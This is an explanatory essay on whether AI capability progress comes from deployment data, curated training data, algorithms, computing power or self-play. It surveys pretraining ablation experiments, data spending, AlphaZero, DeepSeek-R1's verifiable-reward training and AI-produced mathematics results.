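# What drives AI capability progress: deployment data, physical experiments or reasoning ability

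## The question, the competing accounts and the terms they use

Capability progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth in what AI systems can do, from solving mathematical problems to driving cars. Researchers agree that it has been fast but disagree about its causes. Some credit improvements in algorithms and reasoning, which a company can make inside a data centre. Others think a system becomes good only at what it has had the chance to practise, so further gains depend on data from customer use and laboratory experiments. Still others consider computing power the main cause.

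Two essays illustrate the disagreement. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) imagines a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, largely separate from the rest of the economy. He doubts that they would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company, because nobody gets good at most things without practice and the data centre has no patients or companies to practise on. Tom Davidson starts from much the same data centre in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published by his employer, the research organisation Forethought. He expects the AI researchers to discover a way of learning that needs no more data than a human does. They would not need to know how to run a company themselves, because a system that learned this way could pick up real jobs from data that companies could gather in a few months.

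### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about the causes of AI progress often run together three questions:

- What produced the gains in capability that AI companies have already made?
- What limits the next gains, while human researchers still direct the work?
- What would limit AI systems that did AI research themselves?

Reed and Davidson disagree less about the past than their conclusions suggest. Both suspect that better data accounts for a large part of the improvement in what developers get from a given amount of computing. Davidson also accepts that data shortages already reduce the returns to larger training runs and might significantly delay AI systems that do AI research as well as people do. They disagree about what happens once such systems exist. Davidson thinks a shortage of data would slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems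 improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. Reed expects systems that score better and better on their own tests but perform disappointingly outside the laboratory. Evidence about the past bears on this disagreement only indirectly. If today's models needed very large amounts of data, that reflects today's learning methods, which Davidson forecasts AI researchers would replace.

Capability also differs from adoption, which is how widely people use AI systems. A model that can draft a sound contract has the same capability whether ten law firms use it or ten thousand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, which is a measure of adoption. Those who stress practice argue that adoption can also increase capability, because use produces deployment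 data (records of what real customers accepted, corrected or rejected) that developers can use to build new capabilities. Reed complains that most forecasters treat the spread of AI through the economy as irrelevant to how capable it becomes.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections each have a strength, called a weight. Training a network means adjusting its weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a very large corpus and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the size of Claude Opus 5's training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest band on the form. The sources included web pages, licensed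 collections, printed works and the output of other models.

Pretraining gives a network broad knowledge but little sense of what users want. Developers then show it worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure adjusts its weights towards the attempts that scored well. Sometimes the score reflects people's preferences. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compute the score by comparing an answer with the known one or by running a test. Developers call such scores verifiable rewards. These attempts take place in training environments, which are software settings with tasks and a scoring rule, such as a mock web shop where the model must place an order. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist on AI, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that one method has the model make hundreds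 to thousands of attempts at each task. The model must also have some chance of succeeding, or there is nothing to reinforce, which is why developers pay human experts for so many demonstrations.

For about a decade, most capability gains came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computing power during use, when "reasoning systems" write out intermediate steps before they answer.

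After the company releases the model, its weights stay fixed, however often users correct its mistakes. Customers' experience can affect later training if the company includes some of their feedback. Anthropic lists ratings and bug reports from users, chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use, and data from its own employees' work with internal versions. Anthropic (2026) reports that it used this kind of user data to train Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, but the training summary does not include the amounts. This shows that customer use feeds into training, but not how much difference it makes.

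Data thus enters at every stage, as the corpus, the demonstrations, the practice tasks and the users' feedback. Algorithms are the design of the network and the rules for adjusting it. Computing power is used for pretraining, the practice attempts, answering users and the experiments in which researchers try out ideas. These ingredients overlap. Patel describes reinforcement learning as turning computing power into data, since the model produces many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones and the model trains on those. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a journalist's account of the dispute, mentions guesses that AI companies spend around 20% of their computing power on generating data. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, and measures of it also combine the effects of better algorithms and better data.

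### Sample efficiency, generalisation and two ways of learning

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and no self-driving car has come close to that. For language, Patel estimates in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a person takes in some 200 million words by adulthood, at about 2,000 an hour, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the gap close to a millionfold, which is the upper end of the range his numbers give; at 10 trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000. If one also counts everything a child sees and hears, he estimates the human total at tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which narrows the gap considerably but does not close it.

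Generalisation is how far learning carries over to tasks outside the training. Someone who learned to drive in a small car and then drives a van without a lesson has generalised. Davidson suspects that weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation are linked in current models, since both show up as poor performance where data is scarce. He also distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it, and much of his forecast depends on this distinction. A network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, but a single learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games by training on each.

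A model can also learn within a session, without any change to its weights. It does this using its context window, which is the text it can see as it works, including instructions, documents and its own notes. Davidson says this kind of learning already needs far fewer examples than training from scratch, though it has serious weaknesses. Patel illustrates them with an analogy in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Students who have never played the saxophone enter a music hall one at a time, try to play, and write notes for the next student. He argues that however many students take a turn, none will play proficiently on a first try, because at some point the experience has to get into the player's brain. The notes are like text in the context window, and the change in the brain is like a change in the weights. Some researchers want models that keep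 learning from their own work after release by changing their weights, which they call continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, see its absence as a major limit, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful.

### Being short of data

Training data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage, a division that Davidson credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley. Data fall short in quantity when a developer needs more of what it already has, such as Wikipedia articles or coding tasks at the same level of difficulty. They fall short in quality when the examples teach the right skill at too low a level. For instance, a model might have been trained on plenty of mediocre answers to hard mathematics problems and need an expert's step-by-step solutions. They fall short in coverage when they do not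 show the skill at all. Davidson's examples are operating machines in a factory and building a financial model in Excel, where the developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst put one together.

A more sample-efficient model can learn from less data, but it can't learn a skill for which there are no relevant data. Reed makes this point, as does Will DePue in *A Stargate for Data*, an essay that calls for a huge effort to collect data. Reed thinks most tasks of interest are like this. For example, the web has a great deal of advice on raising money for a start-up but hardly any record of the steps people take to do it. Davidson replies that an efficient learner would need only a little such data and that companies could soon collect it.

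### Who holds what

Davidson and several well-known forecasts put reasoning and algorithms first. Reed's examples of these forecasts include the scenario *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and the views of Amodei and his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They all predict that once AI systems can do AI research, other abilities will follow quickly, and that most of the work will happen inside data centres.

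Reed, Bradley and Patel put practice and deployment first. In June 2025 Patel described on the Dwarkesh Podcast site a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do different jobs across the economy and learn while doing them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that companies were building skills into their models through purpose-made training environments, which he found hard to reconcile with a belief that a human-like learner was near. DePue also thinks that the pace of automation depends on how fast companies can collect data about the economy, but he would license much of it or pay experts to produce it. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* calls experts' tacit knowledge the present bottleneck. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in the answer.

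Few people deny that physical experiments limit how quickly results arrive. Transformer reports that both camps mostly accept that trials which must run one after another take time, however clever the experimenter, and Amodei agrees. An AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see a similar limit on how quickly AI systems learn. In their case study of self-driving cars, safety and practical constraints slowed each round of improvement, so development took decades, whereas AlphaZero had needed hours.

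The case for computing power is that researchers need machines to test their ideas before those ideas can lead to progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the returns to AI research as a ratio that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without new hardware. Accounting for limited computing power divides the estimate by about three, bringing it below 1. Davidson doubts that data is an obstacle, but he grants that computing power could very plausibly block the loop, because some algorithmic advances help only in larger training runs.

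### Why the answer matters

Those who expect an early software intelligence explosion think AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics Transformer describes say perhaps five years, twenty or longer. The answer also matters for policy. If capability can grow in private, governments have reason to watch what AI companies do with systems they have not released. Reed thinks the growing attention to this internal use may be misplaced, and that the firms and governments holding records of real economic activity have far more power than they realise. Patel points out that many proposals would have regulators check a model once, between training and release. If models came to learn every day from the work they do, that single check would lose its meaning, and he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. Money is also at stake. DePue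 puts spending on outside data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year and expects total spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030.

Areas of AI work differ in four ways that affect which account fits them. The first is whether anyone can check success. A program can verify a formal proof, but a company may wait years to learn whether its strategy was sound. Checks are imperfect even in coding. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The second is whether a system can repeat its attempts. In an interview with the mathematics presenter Grant Sanderson, Patel called tasks "grindable" if a model can reset them and try again many times in parallel under identical conditions, and the newsletter TheSequence quotes him as saying that "grindability is just as important as verifiability".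 The third is whether the data already exist, as they do for code but not for most negotiations, and the fourth is how long a single trial takes.

TheSequence observes that mathematics, coding and board games do well on all of these criteria. Other fields do well on some but not others. A drug trial, for example, can end in a clear result, but it takes years, and nobody can repeat it on the same patients from the same starting point.

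## Language-model training: how much came from better data, better algorithms and more computing power

Outsiders can study pretraining more easily than any other stage of AI development. Anyone with a modest budget can train one small model the way developers did in 2019 and another the way they do now, then compare the two. Several groups have done so since 2025 to try to find out where the past decade's gains came from.

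### How researchers measure software progress

The usual method compares how much computing different training recipes need to reach the same level of performance. Suppose a 2020 recipe needs 100 units of computing to produce a model that answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, and a 2024 recipe needs 25. The ratio, 100/25 = 4, is the compute-equivalent gain of the new recipe over the old. A developer that uses 100 units with the new recipe gets the performance that the old recipe would have needed 400 units to reach, and forecasters call those 400 units the developer's effective compute.

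Researchers studying commercial models can seldom run this comparison, so they work backwards from the overall improvement. Suppose a company trains a new model with 10 times the computing power of its last one, and the result is as good as the old recipe would have been with 120 times the power. Researchers have usually called the remaining factor of 12 (120 divided by 10) "algorithmic progress". But the company changed its training text as well as its network. The new text might have contributed a factor of 4 and the new network a factor of 3, or the text might have contributed all 12. The only way to find out is to train the old network on the new text and the new network on the old text.

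The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Many researchers use loss, a model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training. Loss is precise, but it is a poor way to compare training datasets, because a model tends to do best on text like its own training text. Test scores avoid this problem but are noisier.

### How large the remainder is

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked backwards from released models. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), into a single capability number C for each model. They then assumed that

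C = k log F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b stands for everything else in the recipe. To estimate k they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share their algorithms and data and differ in how much compute went into them. On average k came to 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

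That 6 is very uncertain. It becomes 5 if k is taken from the first Llama family, 4 if from Llama 2, and 20 if from Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best recipes of their time instead of the most capable models, they got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They call b "algorithmic quality", but it also includes the training data, so their method cannot separate better algorithms from better data. They also had to assume that software progress is equally fast for small and large training runs.

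Anson Ho, the paper's first author, reviewed the wider literature in an essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error bars. Ho acknowledges that his own 2024 study treated all companies as having equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the study's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho's best guess, which includes the stages after pretraining, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says he might guess differently on another day.

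A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how the models themselves changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. At that rate, V3's training recipe should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet Ho thinks the two networks do not look so different. He suggests that the difference could come from better data and a small number of algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

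### The case for data

Ho thinks the best argument for data comes from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who in August 2025 proposed splitting progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of compute and a remainder. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It performs far better than Llama 2, although its architecture (the design of the network) and training set-up are practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of synthetic (model-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Alibaba aimed much of this material at the skills that benchmarks test.

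Millidge compares the two models to a child coached for an exam since birth and a child who has wandered in from the jungle. Part of the measured gain from better data comes from a closer match between the training data and the benchmark questions. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably still win on obscure forum posts from 2008, though he doesn't think those skills matter much. Even so, benchmark gains somewhat overstate improvements in general ability.

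Millidge said he was arguing from experience in the field. He also described an experiment that would settle the question by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. He expected the datasets to make the bigger difference.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment much like the one Millidge had asked for. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they picked one openly published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which researchers had selected from far larger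 web scrapes using classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). A run's compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a fixed budget allows either a large network trained on few tokens or a small one trained on many. They searched for the best split between size and tokens at each budget. Every run used the same method of cutting text into tokens and the same context length, so the results don't capture improvements in either. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

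At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing the corpus brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and changing the recipe brought a gain of 3.7, so data contributed 3.24 times as much as the recipe. The two-by-two table measures each gain against the 2019 corpus and recipe.

| Compute-equivalent gain | 2019 text (OpenWebText) | 2025 text (UltraFineWeb) |
|---|---|---|
| **2019 recipe (GPT-2)** | 1 | 12.0 |
| **2025 recipe (OLMo-2)** | 3.7 | about 15 |

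The gains from the new text and the new recipe overlap. Patel and his co-author measured a joint gain of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. If the separate gains multiplied, the bottom right cell would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The new text gives a gain of 12 with the old recipe but only about 4 with the new one, and the new recipe gives a gain of 3.7 on the old text but only about 1.25 on the new. Data's share of the total therefore depends on which change is counted first. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add up instead of multiplying, it is about 92% if the text changes first and 52% if the recipe does.

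The two authors describe the gains from the recipe and the corpus as mostly independent. They tested all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and found that adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% is interaction and noise. But even if the effects on test scores add at one compute budget, the savings in compute may not multiply, and the joint figure suggests that they don't.

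Some of the results in between are odd. The NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget. The Pile, a corpus whose 22 sources include scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText. The researchers were not surprised by the Pile's result, because OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, and training on code or patents may help little with those. They expect that tests of programming or problem-solving would have given very different numbers.

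They also warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They argue that much of it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, rather than saving compute. As networks and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle until others finish. A technique that keeps a huge training run from collapsing can be indispensable yet show no gain in a tiny run, which would not have collapsed anyway. They compare the older models to sailboats and the newer ones to container ships, which may be no faster but can carry thousands of tons.

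Careful text selection may also help large models less than small ones. A small network has little capacity to spare for bad pages, while a large one can still learn useful things from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a bigger, messier corpus.

### What appears only at large scale

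In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues mainly examined how well these small runs represent large ones. They started from Ho's 2024 estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the innovations responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to measure its contribution. Using a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, they varied components such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) and the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another, they gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7,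 so here too the improvements overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better datasets, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs (networks that use only some of their weights for each token), which they had not tested, brought the total to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Every model has some loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as compute grows. In their fits, ten times as much compute cut this reducible loss by about 19% for a Transformer and about 14% for an LSTM. The difference compounds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

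Gundlach and colleagues then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. They calculate that at this scale the move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, when researchers realised that their networks were too large for the amount of training text, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the Transformer and Chinchilla changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together would contribute a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

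The extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTMs they trained. Ho finds the argument persuasive overall but calls this kind of leap heroic. If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better settings could also reduce the total.

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web corpus and, as they point out, ran no dataset ablations. They also left other people's estimates for data out of their extrapolated total, so the 88% does not imply that data contributed the other 12%. They cite a large study whose authors claimed a tenfold gain for a new dataset, though most older web corpora in that study were within a factor of 3 of one another. They also mention Patel's experiment as a sign that newer corpora could matter more.

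The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Patel and his co-author started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their results exclude the largest algorithmic gain of the period. The experiments roughly agree on later gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that the post-2017 improvements in Gundlach's small Transformers gave a combined factor of only 1.3, and Patel's gave 3.7. Most of the progress since 2012 therefore came from algorithms, but most of the progress in small models since 2019 came from data.

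Algorithms probably matter more relative to data at larger scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs that found gains of 7 and 20 times, well above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, and both found that the gain grows with compute. It also cites one paper's claim that data filtering helps at small scale but loses value as compute grows and eventually does harm. If that is right, the advantage of 3.24 to 1 is a result about small models. The largest runs today use about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten million times the compute at which Patel and his co-author measured it.

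### Where data ends and algorithms begin

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) compares the cost of training GPT-2 with that of nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The cost fell from about $43,000 to $73, or roughly 600-fold, in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for particular machines for 2.5 and better data for 8. These are guesses, and he calls himself far from an expert, but they are fairly close to what Patel's experiment later measured, which was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for algorithms.

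Byrnes also thinks that better data helps on benchmarks and in applications, but probably not on loss. This matters for Millidge's claim because most of the careful work on algorithms uses loss. Comparing models by their loss on one fixed corpus can't show the benefit of training on a better corpus, however useful the resulting model is. Benchmarks can overstate the benefit of better data, because a developer can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Neither loss nor benchmark scores directly measure how much more useful a model has become at work.

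Synthetic data makes it even harder to separate gains from better data and gains from more compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho's example in his Epoch AI essay is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability while using 3% of its training compute. By the usual measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold from better data. But this measure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which produced the data, so part of the gain comes from that earlier compute. Distillation also helps the most capable models less, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

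Filtering data is itself a research achievement. UltraFineWeb used a trained classifier to find good web pages among those that already existed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, counts this kind of work as research and development, separate from spending on the data itself. He notes that the person who designs a filter needs almost no understanding of any individual text. On this view, Millidge can be right that better datasets produced most of the gains, even though researchers with computers produced those datasets.

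If progress came from buying knowledge, a company that wanted further progress would have to find more doctors, lawyers and engineers willing to write down what they know. It would instead need researchers, and enough computing power to test their filters, if progress came from learning how to sort text.

### What companies spend on data

Millidge pointed to spending as evidence for his view. He said that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI developers with labelled data, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion. He also said developers pay people with doctorates and medical degrees to write questions and worked answers. Ho added that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments.

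Computing power costs much more than data from outside vendors. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to its filing for a stock-market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. At that rate, Anthropic alone would spend nearly $12 billion a year on these uses, well above the roughly $7 billion that Will DePue estimates for all outside data vendors combined.

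Greenblatt estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having human experts write or label individual pieces of data. He reasons that this spending seems small compared with what companies pay for researchers and especially for experiment compute. He also thinks AI systems are unusually good at speeding up data production. In his view, training environments have improved mostly because of better AI and research into how to make them, and less because of spending on human labellers.

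He adds that most labelling requires decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model already has. Skills also seem to carry over between fields. He says Anthropic does not appear to hire large numbers of mathematicians or security specialists as labellers, yet its models keep improving at mathematics and cybersecurity. He grants that this carry-over may depend on first having labels in some field.

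This estimate is an informed judgement that nobody has tested. The argument from budgets is its weakest part, since a cheap ingredient can be essential, as yeast is to a bakery. Measuring how much worse a model gets when a developer withholds the expert-written material would settle the question, but companies have published little about that. Experts could also matter a good deal even if the estimate is right. If half a dozen large buyers account for most of DePue's $7 billion, a cap of $100 million each would remove over 90% of it, and a slowdown of even 20% would be noticeable.

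Greenblatt's claim covers only data that people make piece by piece. It is consistent with the finding that better corpora drove much of the progress in small-scale pretraining, because experts did not write the text in UltraFineWeb specifically to train models.

### Better-sorted text

Most of the corpora in Patel's experiment are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They contain no deployment data, and nobody ran a laboratory experiment to produce them, so they are very different from the data that people who stress practice and deployment have in mind. If anything, direct human feedback became less important. The 2019 corpus relied on Reddit users' votes to pick out good pages, but by 2025 a trained classifier picked them.

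The result doesn't support the view that reasoning matters most either. The larger share of the efficiency gain came from better data curation and the smaller share from changes to the learning algorithm, not from more reasoning by the models. Researchers improved curation in ordinary computing facilities by trying a filter, training a small model and checking its score. Greenblatt has remarked that automated researchers could run this kind of trial themselves, so the finding is compatible with a rapid speed-up once AI systems do AI research.

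Filtering can improve the data only so far, because each round works on the same finite archive of pages. Patel and his co-author did not test whether synthetic text can extend that archive. They also consider the pace of pretraining a secondary question, now that so many gains come from reinforcement learning.

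## Mathematics and board games: progress without contact with the outside world

Reinforcement learning produces its own data, so a system can improve a great deal without customers, laboratories or new human-written text, provided that its attempts can be scored exactly and take little time and compute. Board games were the first clear case, and mathematics is now the most important one.

### Self-play in Go, chess and shogi

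DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of programs to play the board game Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody had written good rules of thumb for Go, so the first program, AlphaGo, learned from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

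AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a board position and gives out a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and arrives at its own, usually better, move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

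l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the forecast, the second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

AlphaZero's networks started with random weights, so they played at random at first. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program that used features designed by human grandmasters. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. During training it came to play each of the 12 most popular human openings, although it had never seen a human game.

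This progress was possible because the rules are exact. A program with the rules of chess can simulate the game perfectly, since its simulated games are real games. Even random moves lead to a finished game with a definite score, so learning can start from scratch. In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the games instructive.

AlphaZero used computing power to generate its own training games instead of learning from human ones. DeepMind ran 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so four hours of chess training took about 20,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero is good evidence against the view that progress needs outside data, but it does not show how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from more computing.

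### Learning from checked answers

A language model needs pretraining before it can learn mathematics from its own attempts, because random words almost never make a correct solution. In chess, by contrast, even random moves make a legal game. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its pretrained model V3-Base on its own attempts, without giving it worked examples of reasoning.

At each training step, DeepSeek drew 32 questions and had the model write 16 answers to each. The rewards were verifiable, and in mathematics the model had to put its result in a specified place, such as a box, so that the checking program could find it. The model also earned credit for keeping to the required format. The training procedure then compared each answer's score with the other scores for the same question:

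advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two safeguards kept the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives an advantage of about 1.7 for correct answers and −0.6 for wrong ones, so each correct answer, being rarer, has more influence than each wrong one. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

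A model can therefore learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. If it succeeds once in 100 tries, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a correct one. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance is 1.6%. Developers need problems near the limit of the model's ability, and harder ones as it improves. In board games, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, but in mathematics somebody has to find or write suitable problems.

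The feedback is also crude. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whichever step was responsible for the result. Training therefore makes bad steps more likely when the answer happens to be right, and good steps less likely when it is wrong.

Even so, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after 10,400 training steps, or more than five million attempts. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, though DeepSeek had rewarded only correct results and the right format.

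This first model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was poor at general writing. To make R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and trained the model to give helpful and harmless answers. Some of the prompts for that stage came from users who had agreed to share their data. The users' data helped with conversation, but the large gain in mathematics had come earlier, without it.

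### From competition problems to open questions

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI had corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from somewhat different tests. The errors could have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain a rise from 5% to almost 100%.

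Benchmark problems have known answers. A harder test is whether a model can solve problems that no person has solved, and many such attempts have used the long list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In the first big claim of success, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the list did not know about.

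Later results were more substantial. In January 2026 Storyboard18 reported that several Erdős problems had moved from "open" to "solved", many of them with credit to AI systems. Some systems had worked autonomously, and others had helped by finding earlier research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing problems. It also describes the separate disproof in May of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points in a plane.

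On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's commercial product. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of them. That rate is far lower than the model's predecessors achieved on benchmarks, but remarkable for open research questions.

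Much of this work has not yet been checked. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript also undermined two others that depended on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 more and says it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts with finding the error.

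About 42% of the main results come with a proof that a computer can check, according to Infobae. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The low number of withdrawals, three out of 722, is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because someone has to read a proof closely to find a mistake and many of these are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

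### What a proof checker supplies

Comparing final answers works for problems with numerical answers but not for proofs, where the argument itself is the result. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that such work is hard to verify without expert review. Experts are too scarce and slow to score the millions of attempts that a training run needs.

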